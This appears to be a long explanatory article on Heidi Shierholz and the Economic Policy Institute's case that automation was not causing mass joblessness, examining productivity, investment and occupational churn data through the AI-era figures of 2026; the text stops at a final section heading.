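# Heidi Shierholz and the Economic Policy Institute on robots, productivity and job loss

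## What did Shierholz and the Economic Policy Institute argue?

Heidi Shierholz is an American labor economist and the president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that studies how the economy affects working people. In the second half of the 2010s, while newspapers and magazines warned of a future without jobs, she and her EPI colleagues argued that robots were not causing mass unemployment in the United States. They blamed the stagnation of most workers' pay not on robots but on decades of policy that had left workers with little bargaining power.

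Lawrence Mishel, then EPI's president, recruited Shierholz in 2007 from the University of Toronto, where she was an assistant professor. She left in 2014 to become chief economist at the US Department of Labor under President Obama, returned in 2017 as EPI's policy director and became its president in 2021, according to the Economic Policy Institute's biography, *Heidi Shierholz*. The institute openly campaigns for higher minimum wages, overtime pay and collective bargaining. Unions provided about 27 percent of its funding in 2010–2014 and 12 percent in 2024, and foundations gave most of the rest, according to the institute's *Describing EPI*. This background is relevant because the institute's argument ends in a call for stronger unions. It does not make the argument wrong, and most of the statistics behind it are public and can be checked.

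### The forecasts of a jobless future

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, expected a third of American workers to lose their current jobs to automation, according to *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018). In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Mishel and Josh Bivens, the institute's research director, listed press headlines on the same theme, including Derek Thompson's "A World without Work" in The Atlantic in 2015 and "We're So Unprepared for the Robot Apocalypse" in The Washington Post in 2017.

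Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017. Andrew Yang then centered his long-shot campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination on the threat of mass joblessness, and proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in response. The Week's *How robots became a scapegoat for the destruction of the working class* recounts both episodes and reports that estimates of the threat then ranged from 9 to 47 percent of American jobs.

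Mishel and Bivens pointed out that such studies estimate how many existing jobs machines could take over, but leave out the jobs that automation might create. Even the highest estimate therefore doesn't give the net change in jobs and isn't a forecast of unemployment. This is a sound objection to how reporters and politicians used the numbers, though the net change could still be bad.

### What they accepted and what they denied

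Much of EPI's case separates three claims that the public debate combined. Shierholz and her colleagues accepted that automation causes displacement, the loss of particular jobs to machines or software, whether or not total employment falls. They denied that it causes mass joblessness, a large, lasting fall in total employment or rise in unemployment across the economy, or that it explains stagnant pay and rising inequality. Someone can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a country can have work for everybody and still pay most workers badly, which is roughly how EPI saw the United States.

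John Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel first addressed pay. Their paper *Don't Blame the Robots* (November 2013) is about wages and does not try to settle whether machines reduce the number of jobs. It disputes a theory that economists call skill-biased technological change, which holds that new technology raises the demand for educated workers faster than schools turn them out, so their pay outgrows everyone else's. A newer version of the theory relies mainly on job polarization, in which computers take over routine office and factory work in the middle of the wage scale, and employment grows at the top and the bottom instead.

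Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel argued mainly that the timing of job polarization did not match that of wage inequality. Middle-wage occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment, and high-wage ones growing, since the 1950s, while wage inequality fell in some decades and rose in others. CEPR, the think tank that issued the paper jointly with EPI, wrote in its summary, *Don't Blame the Robots*, that it is hard to blame something that did not change for something that did. In the 2000s, employment shares grew only in low-wage occupations and stayed flat in middle- and high-wage ones, so there was no polarization that decade to explain wage inequality. Widening pay gaps within occupations also accounted for a large and increasing share of the rise in wage inequality. In a separate EPI post, *Are the job polarization data robust?*, Shierholz challenged the polarization charts, starting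 with the 1990s, the decade that seemed to fit the theory best.

The title is stronger than the paper's conclusion. Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel accepted that technological forces might be behind the changes in wages, and concluded only that the existing models failed to represent them. The paper is therefore good evidence against one account of how computers widened wage gaps, but it does not rule out all the others.

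Shierholz left little on record about the subject in 2015 and 2016, when she worked in government. At an October 2015 workshop on automation, she sat on a panel about education and workforce development with David Autor, the MIT economist whose work on polarization she had criticized two years earlier. The agenda in the National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) lists her as a speaker but doesn't include her remarks. Mishel made the argument in those years. In *The Missing Footprint of the Robots*, which used data up to 2014, he reported that productivity and investment had slowed when a wave of automation should have sped them up. He also gave a talk titled "Should we fear the robots?" in December 2016, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Lawrence Mishel speaks at the De Lange Conference* (2016).

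Shierholz rejoined the debate in early 2017, when she and Mishel updated his figures in a short Economic Policy Institute data note, *Robots, or automation, are not the problem*, and extended the case from wages to jobs. The note relies on labor productivity, meaning output per hour worked. Shierholz explained why at a Council on Foreign Relations panel around the same time, *Automation, Job Loss, and the Welfare State*. If a factory replaced a hundred workers with a hundred robots and one person to watch over them, output that used to take a hundred hours of human work would take one, so productivity would rise a hundredfold. If this were happening all over the country, national productivity growth should jump, but she and Mishel found that it had slowed.

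Mishel and Bivens published the longer and more combative report on zombie arguments, without Shierholz, on 24 May 2017. They were responding largely to press coverage of a new study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Shierholz kept making the case in interviews, first in Marketplace's *The threat of robots may be a distraction from other economic issues* (2017) and then at much greater length in *The robots are coming… what now?* (2019), an episode of the investor Nick Hanauer's podcast Pitchfork Economics.

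### How new jobs replace the lost ones

Mishel and Bivens gave the fullest explanation of why unemployment does not rise indefinitely as machines take jobs. Employers automate to lower costs. Some of the savings go to profits, but in time some reach customers as lower prices. Customers then buy more of the cheaper product or spend what they save on other things. Either way, businesses have to hire people to produce the extra goods and services. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family's weekly grocery bill falls from $200 to $150 because farms and warehouses need fewer people. The family might spend the $50 on a restaurant, a dentist or a plumber, and those businesses need staff.

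Automation also creates a smaller number of jobs directly, because people must build, install, program and maintain the machines. In the Economic Policy Institute's *No evidence that automation leads to joblessness or inequality*, Bivens gave the example of the automobile, which eliminated jobs in the carriage trade and created others in car sales, repair and highway construction.

Shierholz's favorite example was farming. She told Pitchfork Economics that agriculture accounted for over 80 percent of U.S. employment in the early 1800s and now accounts for less than 2 percent. A futurist in 1810 who predicted that machines would take nearly all the farm jobs would have been right, but wrong to conclude that Americans would have nothing to do, because the money people no longer spent on food created work elsewhere. Hanauer added that the country had about 7 million people in 1810 and has about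 330 million today, so the economy added jobs for a much larger population even as its biggest source of employment nearly disappeared.

The example is strong, but it shows more about the eventual outcome than about the transition. By Mishel and Bivens's figures, agriculture's share of the workforce fell from around 50 percent in 1880 to 20 percent in 1940, or half a percentage point a year. At that speed, much of the change can happen as old farmers retire and their children choose other work. Government also helped. Susan Lund of McKinsey, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations panel, noted that high school education became universal in the same period and prepared people for jobs off the farm.

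The farming story also assumes that people are still the cheaper or better way to supply whatever the freed money buys next. Freed spending creates jobs only if that is true. Farmhands could move to factories and offices because no machine could yet do most of the work there. If machines could do the new work too, the family's spare $50 would mostly buy more machine output. Mishel and Bivens answered that people who say this time will be different have never explained why. That was a little harsh as a description of the debate in 2017, but it was fair to ask for the explanation. Shierholz told Pitchfork Economics that anyone can appeal only to what has happened in the past.

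Another weak point, which Mishel and Bivens raised themselves, is aggregate demand, the total spending of households, businesses and government. Robots might move income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to the owners of robots, who are richer and save more. Total spending would then grow too slowly, and unemployment could rise. They proposed the usual remedy for weak demand, which is for the central bank or the government to boost spending. That is reasonable economics, but it means their denial of mass joblessness depends on policymakers doing their job. In the same report, they complain that policymakers have repeatedly failed to secure full employment.

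### Why the pace matters

New jobs take time to appear, so a slow change does much less damage than a fast one. Shierholz made the point with self-driving trucks, a technology that many people in 2019 expected to arrive soon. She had looked up the numbers online and told Pitchfork Economics that she was no expert. There were about 2 million commercial tractor-trailers on American roads, at roughly $150,000 each:

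2,000,000 × $150,000 = $300 billion

She argued that nobody was going to scrap $300 billion worth of working trucks overnight and buy more expensive ones. Owners would replace them gradually, while some drivers retired and others changed jobs, as they do every year, so the occupation could shrink a great deal without many drivers losing their jobs.

The arithmetic is right, and the point holds for most heavy equipment. How much it slows adoption depends on how much an owner saves by switching. A trucking firm might retire a working truck early if the saving on drivers' wages were large enough, and a kit that made existing trucks drive themselves would remove most of the obstacle. The argument is weaker still for software, because an office that already has computers can start using a new program without replacing them.

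### Hardship, surveillance and the loss of worker power

The hosts of Pitchfork Economics asked Shierholz what she would say to an Amazon warehouse worker watching new machines arrive. She admitted that economists, herself included, fall into a trap of talking only about the net number of jobs. Some workers will lose their jobs, she said, and the United States is badly set up to help them. She had said earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, that automation would not cause mass unemployment but would cause "real economic hardship for individuals".

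Shierholz worried about how technology could affect people who keep their jobs. Employers could make warehouse workers wear smartwatches that show who takes an extra bathroom break, or which workers are gathering and might be organizing a union. A manager could then fire them or give them bad shifts. Shierholz called the evidence for this anecdotal. She argued that the owners of a unionized warehouse could not impose the watches unilaterally.

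Shierholz went from the watches to explaining why pay had stagnated. She argued that employers start with an advantage because an employer has many workers while each worker has one employer. Unions, minimum wages and overtime rules used to offset that advantage, she said, and in those years the pay of low- and middle-income workers rose along with productivity. Over the next four or five decades, those protections eroded and pay stagnated. The policies Mishel and Shierholz blamed were weaker labor standards, declining unionization, elevated unemployment, unbalanced globalization and lower top tax rates.

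On this view, automation hurts workers mainly because of the jobs they find afterward. Hanauer described a worker who goes from $30 an hour with health insurance to $7.25 without it. Shierholz agreed that this worker's main problem was how bad the remaining jobs were, rather than the machine. She said those jobs were bad because the people doing them had no bargaining power.

The best evidence for this part of the case is again timing. Mishel and Bivens observed that automation, as measured by productivity and investment, advanced quickly from the late 1940s to the early 1970s and again in the late 1990s, and that pay grew across the board in both periods. Automation advanced more slowly from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when pay stagnated. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation by itself holds wages down. It does not show that the decline of unions did so, which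 needs separate evidence. Acemoglu, the other guest on the same Pitchfork Economics episode, disagreed with EPI. He thought the turn against organized labor explained only a small part of what had happened, and gave more weight to the kinds of technology that companies had chosen to develop. The two causes may also work together. If the same machine does more harm where unions are weak, both belong in the explanation, and EPI's emphasis on weak unions is partly a judgment about which cause governments can and should change.

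### The remedy

Shierholz compared her program for displaced workers to a three-legged stool: a safety net, training and good jobs. The safety net meant mainly better unemployment insurance, to provide for people until they found work. She supported training but did not think it was enough. Mishel and Bivens explained that displaced factory workers had found retraining does little good when there is no decent job at the end of it.

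Good jobs mattered most to Shierholz. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she called for higher minimum wages, overtime pay for more workers, paid sick and medical leave, affordable child care and stronger unions. She also wanted the government and the central bank to keep unemployment low, because employers have to offer more to keep workers who can easily find other jobs. When the discussion turned to a universal basic income, she said that if she were to propose anything so large, it would be a job guarantee, which she conceded was "pie in the sky". Under it, the government would give anyone who needed work a job at a living wage.

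Mishel and Bivens maintained that the same policies would be right even if the robot apocalypse came. This is the least convincing step in their argument, because unions and minimum wages improve existing jobs but would do little for people in an economy that no longer needed most of them to work. Eduardo Porter, a New York Times columnist who was on the panel with Shierholz and shared her doubts about a basic income, was more careful. He saw no evidence that technology was destroying a large share of jobs, but said that if it ever did, something like a basic income might make sense.

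## Does slow productivity growth show that automation was not speeding up?

In their 2017 data note, Mishel and Shierholz looked for signs of faster automation in labor productivity and investment. They looked at productivity for the reason Shierholz gave in her example of a factory with a hundred robots, and at investment because businesses have to buy the machines and software that replace workers. Both had slowed, so they inferred that automation was not speeding up.

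In July 2017 Shierholz told Marketplace that the "footprints" of a problem with automation were not showing up anywhere in the data. CEPR's *The Looming Threat of Automation* (2016) had drawn the same conclusion from nearly identical figures.

### The 2017 figures

Mishel and Shierholz worked from data that John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compiles. Their Economic Policy Institute note gives these average growth rates, in percent a year:

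| | 1947–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| All capital | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Information equipment | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | 0.0 | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

In every row of the table, the late 1990s look like a technology boom and 2007–16 looks like the opposite. Businesses kept adding computers and software after 2007, but at less than a third of the earlier pace.

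The figures for 1973–95 fit the inference less well. Spending on information equipment and software grew at double-digit rates for two decades, yet productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year. Heavy spending on computers can evidently coincide with slow productivity growth, so neither measure is a reliable sign of automation by itself. The note is persuasive about 2007–16 because spending and productivity both grew slowly.

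It also matters how much displacement it would take to move these numbers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots implies a loss of up to about 40,000 jobs a year, in an economy with roughly 140 million:

40,000 ÷ 140,000,000 ≈ 0.03 percent

If robots allow the economy to produce the same output with 0.03 percent fewer hours of work, productivity growth that year is 0.03 percentage points higher. The gain is about the same if the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, because then hours stay the same and output rises by 0.03 percent. Nobody could see a gain that small in national data. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, a change about seven times as large, largely because it had revised hours worked downward.

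Suppose machines took a third of American jobs, the share McKinsey expected, over fifteen years. That would be about 3 million jobs a year, or 2.2 percent of the total, and productivity growth would rise from 1.3 percent to about 3.5 percent if nothing else changed. Slow productivity growth is therefore strong evidence that mass displacement was not under way, but it provides almost no evidence about whether robots were hurting workers in particular factories and towns.

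### What could hide faster automation

David Brancaccio, who interviewed Shierholz for Marketplace, suggested that productivity might be growing without statisticians measuring it. She agreed that output is tricky to measure, but thought the government agencies did it pretty well and that errors did not explain the slowdown. She gave no evidence in the short interview, but there are good reasons to agree with her. A constant error could not hide a boom like that of the late 1990s; the error would have to have grown by about 2 percentage points a year. Statisticians are also most likely to miss new output, such as free apps. A robot that welds the same car doors as before does not cause this problem, because the cars still count as output and the hours worked fall.

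Delay is a more serious problem. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe one form of it, the productivity J-curve, which Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in an August 2026 essay. It applies to general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses across the whole economy. To get much out of one, companies have to train workers, reorganize and design new processes. If a company pays a team to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays the team to redesign the company around a new technology, they count the hours but not the result, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Years later the redesign helps the company produce more, and because statisticians never counted it as capital, they overstate productivity growth. Measured productivity therefore dips and then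 climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

The three economists found that the understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies. They estimated that true total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official measure by 2017, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026). In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly gave an older example of delay. Electric light dates from 1879, but electric motors did not transform factories until the 1920s.

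The J-curve still does not support the claim that robots were causing mass displacement in 2017. During the dip, companies use extra labor to adapt to the technology and do not yet produce the same output with far fewer people. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the journalist Feng Difan (2026), in the Chinese-language *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that some companies today have hired many people to work out how to use AI, raising their hours but not their output.

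The J-curve does undermine any forecast based on the 2017 figures. Productivity growth more than doubled from 1995, after two decades of slow growth. An economist who looked only at productivity in 1994 might have concluded that computers would never have much effect.

Weak demand could also have kept businesses from buying machines that already existed. After the Great Recession, many companies had too few customers to justify new equipment, and so many people were looking for work that labor was cheap. If so, automation might take off once sales and wages recovered. The table gives this explanation some support, since capital grew most slowly in 2007–16, but growth in information equipment had already halved in 2002–07, before the recession. Even if weak demand was the cause, automation was still slow. The explanation is a little awkward for EPI, though, because the full employment and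 higher wages that Shierholz wanted would give employers more reason to automate. EPI could reply that displaced workers find new jobs much more easily in such an economy.

A different difficulty comes from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, which replaces workers but lowers costs only slightly, as a supermarket's self-checkout machines might. A lot of this automation might displace many people without raising productivity, depending on which measure of productivity one uses. In an invented example, a firm employs ten people at $50,000 each, replaces five of them with machines that cost $237,500 a year, and produces the same output as before.

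- Output per hour doubles, because five people now do what ten did.
- The firm's total costs fall only from $500,000 to $487,500. It gets about 2.6 percent more output for each dollar of labor and capital combined, so total factor productivity rises by only about 2.6 percent.

Because Mishel and Shierholz used output per hour, large-scale so-so automation should have shown up in their figures, and the machines should have shown up in the capital rows too. In a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report on AI, Bivens and Ben Zipperer defended the same measure. They argued that most people would count checkout scanners and word processors as technological progress, but total factor productivity leaves out what such equipment contributes.

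So-so automation is a bigger problem for EPI's account of how new jobs replace lost ones. A cost saving of 2.5 percent leaves customers with little extra to spend, so it creates few jobs for the five people who lost theirs. If those five take jobs where they produce much less than before, national output per hour will also rise by less than one would expect from the firm's own figures.

### Does faster productivity growth raise unemployment?

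EPI makes a separate claim, which is that unemployment need not rise even when productivity growth does speed up. The arithmetic is:

growth in hours worked ≈ growth in output − growth in labor productivity

In the third quarter of 2025, for example, output grew at an annual rate of 5.4 percent and productivity at 4.9 percent, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hours worked therefore grew at a rate of 0.5 percent. If output had not grown, the same productivity growth would have reduced hours at a rate of almost 5 percent.

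The late 1990s are a better example because the period was longer. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Subtracting Mishel and Shierholz's figure for annual productivity growth in 1995–2002, 3.3 percent, leaves growth in hours worked of around 1.7 percent a year. Employers needed more hours of work even though each hour produced much more.

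The formula is true by definition, so it cannot show that output will always keep up, which depends on aggregate demand. Bivens and Zipperer argued that when output falls short, the cause is usually weak demand. As the economy entered the five recessions from 1980 to 2007, output growth dropped by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Growth in potential output slowed slightly, whereas a leap in technology would have raised it.

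They then compared twelve US business cycles, measured from peak to peak, starting in 1948. Productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year in the cycle that began in 1948, when unemployment averaged 4.2 percent, but by only 1.2 percent a year in the cycle that began in 1973, when unemployment averaged 6.7 percent. Across all twelve cycles, their figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between productivity growth and average unemployment, where −1 would mean that higher productivity growth always went with proportionally lower unemployment. They also found no systematic relationship between productivity growth and the change in unemployment from the start to the end of a cycle.

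Twelve cycles are enough to reject a simple rule that faster productivity growth brings higher unemployment, but too few to show that it brings lower unemployment. Something else, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, could have both slowed productivity growth and raised unemployment. Low unemployment may also contribute to faster productivity growth, since employers have more reason to buy machines when workers are hard to find. The cycles also vary greatly in length. One lasted only from early 1980 to the middle of 1981, and the last, which began at the end of 2019, was still incomplete.

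Bivens and Zipperer had more direct evidence from a 2018 study by Autor and Anna Salomons, which followed individual industries. When productivity in an industry rose by 1 percent, employment there fell by about 0.1 percent. Spending from the extra income added almost 0.1 percent to employment elsewhere, and cheaper supplies for other industries added almost twice as much as the original loss. So new jobs more than replaced the jobs lost to past technologies.

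None of this evidence covers very fast productivity growth, since no cycle in the comparison averaged more than 4.1 percent a year. The most optimistic projection Bivens and Zipperer knew of was that AI would add 1 percentage point, which would raise growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. They were right that this would not be unusual. Syverson agreed that the economy had easily absorbed past booms, which added 1 to 1.5 points, but he thought it might not be able to absorb a boost of 5 to 10 percent a year, which some AI enthusiasts predict.

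### The speed-up since 2022

Productivity is growing faster than it was when Mishel and Shierholz wrote. Luck put its growth at about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 and 2.4 percent since 2022. The more recent rate is slightly above that of 2002–07 and well below that of the late 1990s. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, where most industrial robots are used, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter's figures to mean much.

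Economists disagree about whether AI caused the rise in productivity. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. As Fortune (2026) reported, he pointed to a revision that cut the number of jobs the United States added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity was higher than previously thought, but the revision does not show what caused the increase.

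The industry figures are suggestive at best. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, and its productivity has grown unusually fast since at least 2010. Syverson found that industries that used more AI tended to have larger productivity gains, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It became much stronger when he left out retail, which had gained a lot with little AI, though he warned that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern makes the result less reliable.

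Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI started the speed-up. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, concluded that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the causes of the pickup probably predated the spread of generative AI. At the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries accounted for most of the gains and that AI adoption explained little of the national change. Furman was more favorable to AI, but he told Feng that it might have added a total of only half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, out of a rise of around 14 percent.

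Luck offered a different explanation. Employers kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected business to recover, so they could hire less afterward. In his data, the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdowns in hours. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would slow most. This is good evidence about how the speed-up began, but his industry figures stop in 2024, and AI has improved enormously since then.

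*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), a San Francisco Fed analysis by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, leaves more room for a lasting boom. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth, and got 57 percent from labor productivity but only 21 percent from total factor productivity. When they gave the model data only up to 1997, the results were similarly mixed, even though the computer boom had already begun.

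If faster automation were responsible for the whole 1.1-percentage-point increase in productivity growth, it would be doing the work of about 1.5 million extra people a year in an economy with 140 million jobs. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the productivity test that Mishel and Shierholz used in 2017 can no longer rule out a speed-up on that scale, as it could then.

Slow productivity growth is evidence against mass displacement, but fast growth would not confirm it, because the end of labor hoarding or better management would also raise productivity. Investment, the other half of the test, is also hard to interpret. Carollo and colleagues documented a surge in data center spending, but Luck found that capital as a whole was growing more slowly than in 2013–19.

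The most worrying difference from the late 1990s is in hours worked. At that time, output grew fast enough for hours to rise along with productivity. Over the three years before the San Francisco Fed's analysis, the economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year with almost no growth in employment. Labor-saving technology would produce that pattern, but so would cautious hiring or a workforce that had stopped growing, and productivity data alone are not enough to distinguish among these causes.

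## Do stable occupations and falling unemployment rule out mass displacement?

Productivity figures don't show which jobs are disappearing. If machines were taking over work on a large scale, some occupations should have been shrinking fast while others grew. In their May 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens found that the mix of occupations was changing more slowly than in any earlier decade since 1940. They also pointed to the fall in unemployment after the Great Recession. Both facts are good evidence against mass joblessness in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence against losses in a small group of workers. Most of the worrying findings about AI concern one such group, young people in office jobs.

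### How Mishel and Bivens measured churn

Occupational churn is how far the distribution of employment across occupations shifts over a period. Mishel and Bivens took 250 occupations and calculated each one's share of total employment at the start and end of every decade. They added up the changes, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss, and halved the total because the gains always equal the losses:

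churn = ½ × sum of |share at end − share at start|

Here is an invented economy with three occupations:

| | Share at start | Share at end | Change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Factory work | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Office work | 20% | 25% | 5 |

The changes add up to 20 points, so churn is 10 percent. One job in ten has moved from farming to other work.

For the United States, Mishel and Bivens got these results:

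| | 1940–50 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–10 | 2010–15, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (%) | 13.4 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The last figure covers only five years, so they doubled it to compare it with the ten-year figures. If anything, doubling exaggerates the pace, because some of the changes could have reversed in the next five years.

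The end of mass farm employment explains only a small part of the slowdown in churn. Seven farm occupations fell from 14.3 percent of employment in 1940 to 2.5 percent in 1960, after which farming had too few jobs left for another decline that large. But when Mishel and Bivens recalculated churn without the farm jobs, the rate since 2000 was still 45 percent lower than in 1940–80.

The data came from Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants faster innovation and has little else in common with EPI. In ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), they compared each occupation's change in jobs with the change it would have seen if it had grown as fast as total employment. They added up the differences, ignoring signs, and divided by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. Because they didn't halve the total, their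 figures are a bit more than twice EPI's in a growing economy. A stricter version, which counted a declining occupation only if it had lost jobs outright, showed nearly the same pattern over time.

Atkinson and Wu put churn at over 50 percent a decade in 1850–70, above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980, about 20 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and 14 percent in the 2000s. Their figure for 2010–15 is 6 percent, but it covers only five years, and they compare it with the ten-year figures without doubling it. Doubling matters more when they use a list of occupations from 2010 instead of one from 1950. On the newer list, churn was 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent in 2010–15, which doubles to 20. Change was then about as fast in the early 2010s as in the decade before, and no longer slowing. It was still less than half as fast as in the 1960s, when churn on the same list was 46 percent.

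### What churn can miss

Churn does not measure changes in what people do within an occupation. A secretary who stops typing letters and starts managing calendars is still counted as a secretary. This is a serious gap for studying how computers changed work, but a less serious one for studying displacement, because a worker whose tasks change has not lost a job.

Churn also combines the effects of technology with everything else that moves people between occupations. The number of child-care workers nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, which ITIF attributed partly to changing attitudes about both parents working. Imports from China eliminated factory jobs in the 2000s. Atkinson and Wu simply assumed that trade caused half of that decade's losses in manufacturing occupations, which shows how hard it is to separate the causes. This mostly doesn't weaken EPI's argument, because if technology,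 trade and tastes together moved few people between occupations, technology alone probably didn't move many. But that inference can fail when the causes offset each other, as when an aging population needs more of a service just as machines take over some of the work.

The more important problem is that churn is based on each occupation's share of employed people, so it leaves out people without jobs. Suppose ten farmers in the invented economy of 100 workers lose their jobs and nobody hires them. Farming's share of jobs falls from 50 percent to 44.4 percent (40 of 90), so churn is only 5.6 percent. If factories and offices had hired them, churn would have been 10 percent. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, churn would be zero. Low churn could therefore be a sign that few jobs are being created and displaced workers are staying out of work.

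This could have affected the figure for 2000–10, because the decade ended near the bottom of a deep slump. But if the slump had hidden a large displacement, churn should have jumped after 2010 as those workers found jobs in other occupations, and it did not in Mishel and Bivens's figures. More directly, Atkinson and Wu reported that quarterly job losses fell from about 7.5 percent of employment in the late 1990s to 5.7 percent in 2015. Job gains also fell, however, so people who lost jobs had fewer openings to apply for.

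### Faster change after the pandemic

The best later check is *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), by the Harvard researchers Deming, Ong and Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary. They sorted jobs into 20 broad groups that they could follow from 1880. Like Mishel and Bivens, they added up the absolute changes in employment shares over each decade, but they did not halve the total. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 points to the total, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which added 1.4. Because the groups are so broad, the total does not include moves between similar kinds of office job.

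They concluded that, since 1880, the mix of occupations changed least in 1990–2017 and most in 1940–70. From 1940 to 1970, farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share in transportation occupations fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. Their method differs enough from EPI's for their findings to be useful confirmation, although both rely heavily on the same censuses.

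Occupational churn was lower in 2010–19 than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase arises because twelve years allow more change than nine. That can't be the main reason, though, since adding three years turned one of the lowest figures into one of the highest. Most of the change must have come after 2019, and the pandemic is a likely cause. A 2026 Brookings review similarly found that occupations changed faster in 2019–24 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s.

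Some of this change started before the pandemic and seems to be due to technology. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added 19 million. Productivity in retail was growing unusually fast, much as it had in manufacturing when factories were cutting workers. Deming and colleagues think online stores, which use AI to recommend products and manage stock, took much of the business. The same shift created work for delivery drivers, and the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to over 2.8 million. This is displacement without mass joblessness, as EPI would expect, but the sales clerks didn't necessarily get the warehouse jobs or like them.

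Deming and colleagues disagree with EPI on one point, job polarization in 2000–10. They found strong polarization, while Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel had found none. By 2016–22, low- and middle-paid jobs were both declining relative to high-paid ones.

### The recovery after 2009

Unemployment fell from 10 percent in late 2009 to under 5 percent in 2017. Mishel and Bivens argued that this was hard to reconcile with a surge of automation. If machines had permanently replaced the workers who lost jobs in the recession, employers would not have needed to hire as sales recovered. Jobs broadly did come back as customers returned, as would be expected if the losses had come from a drop in spending.

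The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it also falls when people give up. The prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, avoids this problem and leaves out most students and retirees. By Mishel and Bivens's own figures, it was still 4.1 percentage points lower in 2016 than at its peak in 2000. In 2017 a pessimist could reasonably have said that unemployment had recovered because displaced workers had stopped looking.

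Mishel and Bivens had a decent answer based on timing. The rate fell by 3.3 points around the 2001 recession and by 5.4 points around the Great Recession, then regained 3.5 of those points. Steady automation would not produce such sudden drops. But employers may do much of their automating during recessions, so the timing did not rule out automation as a cause.

Employment data from the next few years came close to settling the question. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, the prime-age employment rate averaged about 80 percent in 2019, up from about 78 percent in 2016, which closed more than half of the gap with 2000. It fell sharply in the pandemic but was back to nearly 81 percent by 2023, about a point below the 2000 peak. Most of the people who in 2016 seemed to have left work for good were evidently employable once employers wanted more workers. EPI was right about this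 when many commentators wrongly blamed technology.

The total can still hide a group that did badly. Deming and colleagues note that the automation of blue-collar production work disproportionately affected less educated men, and that men's labor force participation has declined. Rising employment among women can offset such losses in the national rate.

### AI and the missing young workers

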